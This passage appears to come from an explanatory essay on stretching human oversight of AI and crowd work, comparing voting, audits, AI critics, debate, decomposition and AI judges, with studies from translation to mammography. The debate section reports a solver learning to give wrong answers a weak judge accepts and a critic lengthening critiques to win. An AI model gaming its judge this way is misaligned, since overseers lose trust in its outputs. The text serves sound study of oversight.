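Distributed Proofreaders shows its volunteers every word on the page, but reCAPTCHA never showed anyone the words it didn't flag. Of those unflagged words, 99.74 percent were right. If the system flagged a quarter of the words in the newspaper articles too, about 18,000 words entered the final text unchecked, and about 47 of them were wrong, which is more than a fifth of the 216 errors. Even if people had read every flagged word perfectly, about 0.2 percent of all the words would still have been wrong.

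If both programs had read "hear" as "bear," the system would have accepted the error, because the two readings matched and "bear" is in the dictionary. When both programs missed a word entirely, the system had nothing to flag. Von Ahn and colleagues found that the most common errors came from such failures to separate words or line them up correctly.

Still, the flagging rule worked well. Both programs misread 7.3 percent of the words in the test. If about 0.2 percent got through without a flag, the rule caught roughly 97 percent of the words both programs misread, either because the two wrong readings differed or because neither was a real word. The rule would work less well with modern software that corrects its output to make sense, because two such programs could easily agree on a plausible wrong word.

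A requester can measure how many errors a rule like this misses by having people check a random sample of unflagged items. The sample has to be large when errors are rare. At reCAPTCHA's rate, 1,000 unflagged words would contain only two or three mistakes.

### Repairing a translation without knowing both languages

Far fewer people can check a translation from Haitian Creole than can check a scanned English word. *The Value of Monolingual Crowdsourcing in a Real-World Translation Scenario* (Hu, Resnik and colleagues, 2011) tested MonoTrans2, a system that divided the job between people who each knew only one of the languages. The test used text messages that people in Haiti had sent to an emergency number after the 2010 earthquake.

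Google Translate first translated each message into English. English speakers could then mark a phrase that made no sense, suggest a better sentence or vote on the existing versions. The software translated new suggestions back into Creole and found the part of the original message that matched each marked phrase. Creole speakers could reword that part, explain it with a picture or a web link, or vote on the back-translated versions. A reworded message went through Google Translate again, which gave the English speakers a new translation to work on.

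Two judges compared the results with a reference translation, and a sentence counted as correct only if both gave it full marks for meaning. In the main test set, 23 of 60 sentences (38 percent) were correct, compared with 15 (25 percent) for Google Translate alone. In a second set of 76 sentences, the figures were 30 and 18. These sentences had received the most attention, with at least three versions and three votes for the winner. Only 207 of the 1,347 messages reached that stage, so the results show how the method performs when people finish the work.

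Hu and colleagues had earlier tried the method on children's books, with German and Spanish speakers. Nearly 70 percent of the sentences were fully correct, up from 10 percent for the machine translation. The emergency messages were harder because they contained abbreviations and didn't form a continuous story.

The group produced about 300 words a day, far fewer than the 2,000 a professional translator typically manages. Only four Creole speakers took part, some of them from an internet café with an unreliable connection. The researchers think a real emergency would attract many more volunteers.

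The English speakers could help because bad machine translation often produced phrases that made no sense, and they could ask for an explanation of those phrases. They would have had no reason to question a clear sentence with the wrong meaning. A Creole speaker might have noticed the mistake in the translation back into Creole, but that translation could also hide the error or add another.

### One edit of a machine draft

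By 2024, the best machine drafts could compete with professional work. *Beyond Human-Only* (Liu, Riley and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven ways of producing a translation. Each started with a professional's translation, a draft from one of the best machine systems or a draft from a middling one. Other professionals or a language model then edited that text, or it was left unedited. Expert raters marked the errors in 460 English–German passages and 1,175 Chinese–English sentences. The table shows the average error score for seven of the methods, where lower is better, and the cost relative to one human translation.

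| Method | English–German | Chinese–English | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 3.79 | 2.05 | 1.0 |
| Human translation, one human edit | 3.53 | 1.91 | 1.6 |
| Human translation, two human edits | 3.70 | 1.82 | 2.2 |
| Human translation, model edit | 2.76 | 1.82 | 1.0 |
| Best machine draft | 3.30 | 2.22 | near 0 |
| Best machine draft, one human edit | 2.98 | 1.87 | 0.6 |
| Best machine draft, model edit | 3.36 | 1.94 | near 0 |

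In German, a machine draft with one human edit was significantly better than a human translation with two human edits, while in Chinese–English they were statistically tied. The researchers estimated that the machine draft and its edit cost about a quarter as much.

Liu and colleagues didn't publish what they paid. The cost figures assume that editing a translation costs 60 percent as much as writing one, an estimate based on earlier studies and internal data. But the ranking doesn't depend on that number. Even if editing cost 90 percent as much as translating, the machine draft with one edit would cost 0.9 times as much as an unedited human translation, and the human translation with two edits would cost 2.8 times as much.

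### Who overlooks which errors

The second human edit brought no clear benefit in either language pair. Human editors changed only 35 percent of the German passages that a person had translated, but 68 percent of those from the best machine, even though the machine's passages started with better scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that editors tend to miss other people's mistakes because human phrasing is familiar to them.

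The model that edited the translations, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, did better on human work than on machine drafts. It reduced serious errors in the human German translations by 27.8 percent, while human editors reduced them by only 2.7 percent. On the machine drafts, the model's edits increased serious errors by 8.5 percent, while human editors reduced them by 4.3 percent. Those drafts came from OpenAI's GPT-4, so using a model from another company wasn't enough to make the second look useful. A person and a model came closer to being two independent checkers than two people or two models did.

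The Chinese–English results support this explanation less strongly. Human editors again improved machine drafts more than they improved human translations, by 0.35 points compared with 0.14. But the model also improved the machine drafts, by 0.28 points, slightly more than it improved the human translations.

The comparison also depends on who did the human translation. The researchers scored a second set of professional translations, the test's official references. The German ones scored 2.80 without editing, better than the edited machine drafts. The Chinese–English ones scored 5.63, the worst of all eleven methods. So a requester with an excellent translator may not gain any quality by starting with a machine draft, though doing so would still save money.

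The systems in this experiment are now old, and editors may find much less to fix in the output of newer models. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) cites several studies in which models translated single sentences about as well as people, or better. Human editing may then improve ordinary text very little, and the few remaining errors may be hard to see. The experiment would have to be repeated with current models to find out whether people still catch the models' errors.

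### When a model disputes a human label

People and models may also complement each other in labeling pictures. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that researchers have long used to measure how well software recognizes objects. Its main test set has 50,000 images, each with one label chosen from 1,000 categories. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, found that about 12 percent of those labels are wrong, including the labels on the 3.8 percent of images that show nothing from any category. A third of the images show objects from several categories, though the original label could name only one.

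In an earlier stage of this project, described in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators relabeled 31,250 of the images. Annotators then reviewed the roughly 3,000 images where the new labels did not include the original one. For each image, they saw the original label, their team's new label, and the answers of two AI models, one of which was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The four answers appeared in random order, and the annotators did not know where each came from.

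GPT-4o had given a usable answer that disagreed with the team's on about 1,500 of these images. The annotators adopted its answer or added it to their own on 52.6 percent of the disputed images with a single label, and on 49.5 percent of those with several labels. So the annotators later judged the careful new labels wrong or incomplete on roughly half of the disputed images.

The images were unusually difficult, so this doesn't mean that half of all the new labels needed correcting. The annotators would have changed some labels on a second look even without the model's answer, and the experiment had no group that looked again without it. Seeing the answer may also have persuaded some of them to accept a doubtful label. Hiding its source prevents people from deferring to a machine or dismissing it, but Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that anonymous predictions "may still nudge" annotators.

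In the other half of the disputes, the annotators did not adopt the model's answer. Volkov and colleagues conclude that trained people working with a model do better than either alone. In the project's current phase, annotators are revisiting images they have already labeled and can consult predictions from newer models.

Models can also help choose which images people should recheck. Volkov and colleagues took two models that tend to make different mistakes and looked at images on which they agreed. On ImageNet, the models' shared answer contradicted the corrected labels 4.7 percent of the time. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that nobody has corrected in this way, it contradicted the labels on 11.2 percent of 6,801 images, or about 760. If the models are wrong as often on both sets, about 436 of those 760 labels are wrong. People who checked only those 760 images would then find a mistake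 more than half the time. They would miss any wrong label that matched both models' answer, just as reCAPTCHA's visitors never saw a word that both programs had misread as the same dictionary word.

### Notes that models write and people rate

In Community Notes, a system on the social network X, volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note under the post only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. People wrote all the notes until September 2025, when X began letting AI systems propose them too. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had suggested this arrangement, in which people and models both write notes but only people rate them.

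Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months. It wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human ones. But raters judged 1.1 percent of the AI notes unhelpful overall, and 4.1 percent of the human ones.

The AI notes were probably not worse, despite their lower display rate. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and got about half as many ratings. The scoring method also favors notes with more ratings. In Li and Bakker's analysis of individual ratings, politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher than human notes. The advantage was similar among left-leaning raters but only about one point among right-leaning ones. When the analysis included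 only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still had higher helpfulness scores, but the difference in how many qualified for display was not statistically significant.

X's own AI writer works on a far larger scale. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* how the AI writer selected what raters saw in June 2026. The table follows the posts in its largest feed, which includes posts that only one user has questioned.

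| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
| A model predicted that a note could succeed | 116,649 |
| A model drafted a note | 76,787 |
| The draft passed the automatic filters and went to raters | 8,981 |
| Raters approved a note | 946 |

Raters therefore saw notes on about 1.3 percent of the posts. Another program then tracked the ratings and could withdraw a note after as few as three ratings if it predicted the note would fail. This saves volunteers a lot of time. The AI writer produced 52 percent of the notes X displayed that month, but its notes received only 22 percent of the ratings.

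This filtering keeps some useful notes from reaching the raters. The feed contained 73.4 percent of all the posts on which raters later approved a human-written note. The first prediction step reduced that share to 55.8 percent, discarding about a quarter of such posts in the feed. People can still write notes on the discarded posts. Among posts with an approved note, 30 percent had no AI note.

Another 42 percent had only AI notes. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, take this as a sign that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. Some of those posts may not have attracted a human writer even without an AI note.

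Both papers measure whether raters approved of a note, not whether it was true. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97 percent of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes. X's writer learns from past ratings what people are likely to approve, and its filters remove drafts that raters would probably reject, so the false notes that remain will tend to be convincing. As with the stronger programming models discussed earlier, there may be fewer mistakes, but raters will catch a smaller share of them.

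Checking drafts also does nothing for posts that never get a note. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found no note on 93.1 percent of the false claims it examined about the November 2026 US elections. Renée DiResta, a researcher who built an AI writer to address such claims, notes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. X therefore now chooses most of the machine drafts that volunteers see, though volunteers still decide which notes appear.

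### Checking the facts that matter most

X's writer sends people the drafts they are most likely to approve. A requester could instead send them the items whose errors would do the most damage. *Query-Guided Analysis and Mitigation of Data Verification Errors* (Schreiber and Amsterdamer, 2026) shows how to choose those items in databases where a program or a person has already marked each fact correct or incorrect, with some chance of being wrong.

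One of their examples is a database with ten entries, each listing the same person as the founder of a different company. The person has founded a company if at least one entry is true. Suppose each entry is marked correct or incorrect, and each mark independently has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If all ten entries are marked correct, the answer "yes" is wrong only if all ten marks are wrong, which practically never happens. If all ten are marked incorrect, the answer "no" is wrong if even one mark is wrong, which happens 65 percent of the time. Each mark is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, but rechecking the marks is worthwhile only in the second.

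Sometimes checking one fact makes the answer less certain. Suppose an answer requires two facts to be true. The first is marked correct and the second incorrect, each with a 30 percent chance of error, so the answer is "no." If both facts are true, the chance of getting these marks, and so the wrong answer, is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 percent. Confirming the first fact until its mark has a 5 percent chance of error raises this to 0.95 × 0.3, or 28.5 percent, because the answer now depends mostly on the second fact, which nobody has rechecked. Schreiber and Amsterdamer call facts like the first one risky, and their program selects them in groups when it can't find a safer one to check.

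One test of the program used a question about sports teams that drew on 322 facts from a database compiled automatically from the web. A small, cheap language model first marked each fact. The program then chose which facts to send to a crowd and how many votes to buy, up to 100 in total. The database had returned 90 percent of the true answers before the checks and returned 96.6 percent after them, with no false answers either time. F1, a score that combines the share of true answers returned with the share of returned answers that are true, rose from 0.947 to 0.983.

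A budget of 100 votes was too small to cover every fact even once, so a requester had to choose which facts to check. The gain was small in absolute terms. The percentages fit a total of 30 true answers, of which the database returned 27 before the votes and 29 afterwards. The researchers also used human labels as the answer key, taking the majority where a fact had several, so a mistake that most people shared would not have shown up.

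### How a draft influences the person checking it

People who correct a draft usually keep much of it. In the translation experiment, human editors worked on German drafts from the best machine and the middling one. Editing lowered the error score from 3.30 to 2.98 for the best machine's drafts and from 6.45 to 3.83 for the middling one's. This removed about three quarters of the difference between them, but the weaker drafts still led to worse translations. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared drafts from three newer systems and found the same tendency among professional translators. Poor drafts had less effect on the language-technology specialists who edited them.

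This could happen because editors run out of time or miss difficult errors. It would be more worrying if people accepted mistakes from a draft that they would not have made on their own, which psychologists call automation bias when the suggestion comes from a machine.

Some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions, some deliberately wrong, from what they were told was an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the most experienced were right only about 46 percent of the time, and the least experienced about 20 percent. Part of that gap may come from good advice raising accuracy rather than bad advice lowering it. In a 2012 review of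 medical decision software, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found that people who received wrong advice were 26 percent more likely to make an incorrect decision than people who received none.

These results may not carry over to text, where the evidence is more indirect. The professional translators left 13 to 25 percent of planted false error marks in place, but those marks looked like a colleague's work. People might find a fluent machine draft more persuasive than those marks, or they might distrust it because a machine wrote it. The heavy editing of machine translations suggests distrust.

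Even modest bias matters when drafts are nearly always right. Let a be the share of drafts that are right, d the share of wrong drafts that the checker corrects, and s the share of right drafts that the checker spoils. Checking improves the result only if

(1 − a)d > as

Suppose a checker introduces an error into one of every 200 correct drafts. If 80 percent of the drafts are correct, the checker does more good than harm by fixing more than 2 percent of the wrong ones. If 98 percent are correct, the checker has to fix more than about 25 percent of the wrong ones. So if a requester switches to a better model, the same checkers, now bored and more trusting, may start to make the work worse.

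reCAPTCHA avoided the problem by keeping the software's guess off the screen and counting it as a vote afterwards. That works for single words but gives up the main saving in longer work, since a translator who can't see the draft has to start from scratch. A compromise is to hide the draft for a random tenth of the items. At the costs that Liu and colleagues assume, this would raise the average price of a translation from 0.6 to 0.64.

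The hidden tenth would also show how much the drafts influence people. Suppose the software misreads some smudged words, such as reading "hear" as "bear." If people who type those words without seeing the draft make the same mistakes 10 percent of the time, and people who see the draft leave the mistakes in 40 percent of the time, then the draft causes three quarters of the mistakes in the second group.

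## Other ways of stretching human oversight

Voting averages out random errors, so it needs checkers who are usually right. It may not help much if people who see a machine draft leave in mistakes they would never have made themselves. Some other methods are meant to make each checker right more often by providing a list of suspected flaws, two opposing arguments or a smaller question. Others are meant to reduce the number of human checks by having people look at a sample or having a model do some of the judging.

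### Auditing a random sample

Suppose a requester has 10,000 transcribed sentences, picks 300 at random and finds no errors in them. If 1 percent of the 10,000 were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent. The requester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. At the same confidence level, a sample of n items with no errors puts the rate below about 3/n. One error among the 300 raises the limit to 1.6 percent, and two errors raise it to 2.1 percent.

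The sample doesn't have to grow with the job. Three hundred sentences support almost the same conclusion whether the job has 10,000 sentences or a million. At a penny per reading, the audit costs $3 in both cases, while a second reading of all million sentences would cost $10,000.

The reliability of a clean sample depends on how well the auditor catches errors. If the auditor notices 80 percent of errors, the limit rises from 1 percent to about 1.25 percent. If the auditor reads the smudged "hear" as "bear," as the typist did, that error isn't counted. But because an audit covers so few items, the requester can have each one checked unusually well. Having three people compare each of the 300 sentences with the scan and a different edition would take only 900 readings.

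An audit repairs nothing outside the sample, so the requester may want to send the whole batch back if the sample contains an error. But this rule rejects some good batches and accepts some worse ones. A good batch with one error in 1,000 sentences fails 26 percent of the time, and a worse one with an error in every 200 passes 22 percent of the time.

Sampling therefore suits work in which each error does a little harm and the total matters. If one of the 10,000 sentences gives a dangerously wrong dose of a medicine, the sample has a 3 percent chance of including it. The result also applies only to the process that produced the batch, so the requester has to sample again after switching to a new model or a new group of typists.

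### Critics that point out flaws

An audit doesn't make the checkers any better, but an AI critic could. The critic is a model that reads the work first and lists suspected flaws, which a person then confirms or dismisses.

An early example was CriticGPT, which OpenAI described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors inserted mistakes into code that ChatGPT had written and described them, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT on these examples. On code that contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

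How much a critic helps depends on how carefully the reviewer checks the parts the critic didn't flag. Suppose a reviewer alone finds 60 percent of the flaws in a program, and a critic flags 70 percent of them. If the reviewer confirms nine out of ten of the flagged flaws and still finds 60 percent of the others, the two together catch 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 81 percent. If the reviewer checks less carefully and finds only 10 percent of the unflagged flaws, the total drops to 66 percent, only 6 points more than the reviewer would have found alone.

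Some evidence suggests that critics do steer people in this way. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a feasibility study in which a detailed AI critique covered a broad range of evidence but also seemed to influence which issues the human supervisors noticed. A much larger experiment, at the machine-learning conference ICLR, offered AI feedback on 20,000 reviews of research papers. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that 27 percent of the reviewers revised their reviews, and that the revised reviews were 80 words longer and more informative. It is harder to tell whether they were also more accurate, because there is no answer key to check them against.

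Medicine offers better measurements, because doctors can often establish the right answer later. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews trials of doctors working with AI. In a colonoscopy trial, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8 percent of patients when software pointed out suspicious spots during the examination, compared with 40.4 percent without it. But in a trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and doctors without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

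A doctor can confirm a suspicious spot by looking at it more closely, but judging a suggested diagnosis takes much the same knowledge as making one. The doctors in the second trial may therefore not have known when to change their minds. A critic probably helps most when a flaw is hard to find but easy to recognize.

People who routinely have help may also get worse at finding things on their own. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors' rate of finding adenomas without software fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after they had used it routinely. The study was a before-and-after comparison with no randomized control group, so something else may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, it would make reviewers worse at finding flaws that the critic misses.

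### Two models argue before a judge

A critic presents only one side. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The method depends on true answers being easier to defend than false ones against an opponent looking for flaws. If they are, a person who could not answer the question alone might still see which side's argument failed.

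Earlier experiments with debate gave mixed results. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people judged more accurately after a debate than after "consultancy," in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. But much of the positive evidence came from tests in which the debaters could read and quote a text that the judge could not see, which gave the judge new facts as well as arguments.

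Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden text. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported early research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. People chose a statement before and after reading the debate. About half started with a mistaken belief about the general subject, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

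Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. This contrast is weaker than it looks because the debate group began below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so its score would have risen even if people had merely become unsure of a false belief. Judging by the percentages, the groups also had only about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. But in a larger pool that included other participants who had read debates, 61.3 percent chose correctly, which is clearly better than guessing.

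The judges had some sense of when they were right. In that pool, judgments with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were correct 74 percent of the time. A requester could accept those and send the rest to someone else, though the savings would be modest. Raising the threshold to 85 left only 28 percent of the judgments, and these were hardly more accurate.

Carro and colleagues also re-counted the judgments as votes within small groups. The votes were right 62.5 percent of the time, or 65.3 percent when weighted by the judges' confidence. The jury theorem predicts a gain of about this size, since three independent judges at 61.3 percent would reach 67 percent. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent.

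The strongest evidence against debate comes from *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), in which 369 people judged debates about detective stories. Changing one side's rhetoric, but not the facts of the story, moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers kept only altered debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But training a model to win debates would also select for whatever sways the judge.

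In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions, while a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. When they trained the solver without a critic, it increasingly produced wrong answers that the judge accepted. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 percent without it, and 77.3 percent when an answer key replaced the judge.

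But in early runs, the critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe longer critiques. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, though Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a critic may then not have room to explain a subtle error. None of these debates had a human judge, and human judges may have different weaknesses.

AI judges don't reliably benefit from debate either. In Carro and colleagues' tests without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Using seven AI judges instead of three made no significant difference. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate gave the weaker side its best chance of catching a stronger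 system, though in all four games that chance fell as the stronger system improved.

### Breaking the work into steps

Someone who can't judge a whole argument may still be able to check one step of it. But a long chain of steps has many places to go wrong, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in his 2016 essay *Reliability Amplification*. If a task combines ten decisions, each with a 1 percent chance of being bad, and one bad decision spoils the result, the task fails about 10 percent of the time.

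Christiano's answer was to combine decomposition with voting. Several independent copies of the decision-maker make each small decision, and a rule combines their choices, much as von Neumann combined unreliable components. If three copies vote on each of the ten decisions and their errors are independent, a decision goes wrong 0.03 percent of the time and the whole task 0.3 percent. This takes three times the work and removes about 97 percent of the failures. The million-move puzzle solution described earlier also combined decomposition with voting, but used a lead rule instead of a fixed panel.

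*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes two ways that checking a step somebody else wrote can fail. The check may let a false claim through even when the person follows it correctly, or the person may carry it out incorrectly. Suppose that, with both problems included, a checker rejects 80 percent of false steps but also 3 percent of true ones. An argument with ten true steps then survives only 74 percent of the time. If three independent checkers decide each step by majority vote, the argument survives 97 percent of the time, and the chance of catching a false step rises from 80 to 90 percent. However, this means paying for thirty judgments instead of ten.

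In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), researchers at Ought, a nonprofit research group, described a test in which people checked short, structured arguments for claims about movie reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. This exposed some of the arguments for false claims, because they contained an implausible step. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and the researchers called the method brittle, even for arguments with only a few steps.

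Voting could settle some of those disagreements, but not the ones caused by missing context. Suppose a step reads, "The reviewer calls the ending brave, so the reviewer liked it." Someone who has read the whole review may know that "brave" was sarcastic, but a hundred people who see only that step would probably approve it. Soylent's conflicting edits had a similar cause.

Splitting up the work also takes effort. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, Ma (2026) argues that AI has made scientific papers much easier to write but not much easier to check, partly because every reviewer has to work out from the prose which evidence supports which claim. Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that links its claims to their evidence and assumptions. If making the blueprint takes the author five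 hours and saves each of four reviewers two hours, it saves three hours overall, and later readers benefit too.

The idea comes from a tool for computer-checked mathematics that divides a long proof into small claims that different people can work on. Software then confirms that the claims together form a complete proof. Ma acknowledges that other sciences have no such guarantee. A reviewer could approve every link in a blueprint without noticing that the author had left out an inconvenient experiment. Ma has built a prototype, but no one has yet shown that it saves time.

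### Letting a model judge

An AI judge makes most decisions without a person. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents one called the Universal Verifier, which decides whether an AI agent has done what a user asked on the web, such as buying a certain product. The record of one attempt may contain dozens of screenshots, and the agent may have gone wrong in only one of them.

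The verifier writes a list of criteria from the user's request before it is shown what the agent did. The researchers separated writing the criteria from scoring the attempt because a model that did both at once tended to tailor the criteria to the agent's behavior. The verifier then finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion and compares them with the agent's claims. One typical record, with 47 screenshots and three criteria, took 65 calls to a language model and no human time.

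Rosset and colleagues report that the verifier agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On 106 records, each labeled by at least two people, kappa was 0.58 between the verifier and the combined human verdicts, and 0.53 to 0.57 between pairs of people. The comparison slightly favors the verifier, since a combined verdict is less erratic than one person's. They also report a kappa of only 0.39 between the verifier and the verdicts people reached before seeing its opinion, so the claim may depend on which human verdicts one uses.

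Measuring agreement doesn't show who was right. The two annotators initially disagreed about 22 of the 106 records, and each time one of them had to be wrong. At least 10 percent of their initial verdicts were therefore wrong, even if every verdict they shared was correct.

Some of the shared verdicts were probably wrong too. After the annotators read the verifier's reasons, they changed 34 verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator had approved an agent's search for the cheapest used Porsche that met certain conditions because the agent had set the right filters. The verifier's explanation showed that a cheaper car was visible in the results. If most of the changes were corrections like this one, the annotators had been giving too much credit to work that looked methodical, and a more accurate judge would have matched their original verdicts less often. But the annotators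 may instead have been deferring to the verifier, in which case their later agreement is weak evidence that the verifier was right. To find out which happened, someone would have to establish the right answers independently, perhaps by repeating the tasks.

The verifier errs mainly by being too strict, judged against the human labels. It accepted 8 percent of the failures in this set and about 1 percent in another set of 140 records, but it rejected nearly a third of the successes in both. In this set, its approval multiplies the odds that an attempt succeeded by 0.69/0.08, or about 8.6, compared with 1.7 for Soylent's voters. The verifier is therefore good at picking out successful attempts, as long as the requester can accept losing nearly a third of them.

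The Universal Verifier is less reliable for measuring how often an agent succeeds, and other AI judges can give very different results. On one benchmark, the original AI judge put a GPT-5 agent's success rate at 90.6 percent, while the Universal Verifier put it at 71.0 percent. The verifier still saves a lot of human labor. People labeled 246 records to test it, and it then scored almost 3,000 by itself.

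### A trial of one reader or two

Most of these experiments measure how well people or models judge prepared examples. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, a large Swedish study, instead used an AI system in routine breast screening, where a mistake could delay a cancer diagnosis. In European screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, or breast X-ray. MASAI tested whether software could decide which women needed the second reader.

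Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other group, software scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, about 7 percent, and one radiologist read nearly all the rest.

The software also helped the radiologists read the images. They saw the risk score from the start, and for scores of 8 and above they could turn on marks around suspicious areas after a first look without them. They were instructed to call back women in the top 1 percent of risk for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 39 percent of these women. Radiologists in both groups could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists.

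*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers that screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which screening missed and which were found before the next screening or within two years.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
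|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers that screening found (%) | 80.5 | 73.8 |

The AI group needed 44 percent fewer readings, and its screening found 29 percent more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. The evidence on missed cancers is less decisive. The researchers aimed to show that the AI group would have at most 20 percent more interval cancers than the other group. The AI group had 12 percent fewer, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial therefore met its goal, but the reduction could be due to chance.

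The interval-cancer rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. Randomly assigned groups of this size should contain similar numbers of cancers, so most of the extra ones would probably not have come to light within two years without AI. Finding them early is valuable if they would eventually have become dangerous, but any women whose cancers would never have caused harm were treated unnecessarily.

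The extra cancers were of fairly reassuring types. Most were small invasive tumors, and the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never spread, did not increase. But as Sánchez points out, none of the trial's published analyses measured unnecessary diagnoses or deaths from breast cancer.

The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Most women had one reader instead of two, but that reader saw a risk score and sometimes marks on the image. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. In the trial, readers found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group than in the other group, with far fewer readings. Dropping the second reader for low-risk women probably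 led to few missed cancers, and the software's help more than made up for them.

The second readers in both groups could see the first reader's assessment, as was standard practice in the region, so their checks were not independent. Blind second readings might have been harder for the AI-supported method to match. The trial used one AI system, one make of X-ray machine and 16 mostly very experienced radiologists, so a clinic with different equipment or less experienced staff might get different results.

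Screening also provides feedback that many other kinds of oversight lack. Biopsies show whether the suspicious findings were cancer, and follow-up reveals many of the missed tumors. The software's makers could use these results to train and test it. A company deciding which AI-written legal documents needed a second lawyer might not learn for years, if ever, which ones contained a serious mistake.

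### Comparing and combining the methods

The table lists only human work. Running a model usually costs little by comparison, although 65 calls for a single verdict can add up.

| Method | What the person does | Human work per item | What must be true | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Answers or judges alone | One judgment per vote | Most checkers are right, and for different reasons | A shared mistake wins |
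| Sampling audit | Checks a random part thoroughly | Close to none in a large job | Errors are common enough to appear in the sample | Errors outside the sample remain |
| AI critic | Confirms or dismisses suspected flaws | About one judgment, plus false alarms | Flaws are easy to recognize once someone points them out | The person stops looking elsewhere |
| Debate | Reads both sides and picks a winner | One long judgment | Truth is easier to defend than falsehood | Rhetoric beats evidence |
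| Decomposition | Checks one small step | One judgment per step, plus the splitting | Sound steps make a sound whole | The checker lacks the context |
| AI judge | Labels test cases | Close to none in a large job | The test cases resemble the real work and have the right labels | The judge and the labels share mistakes |
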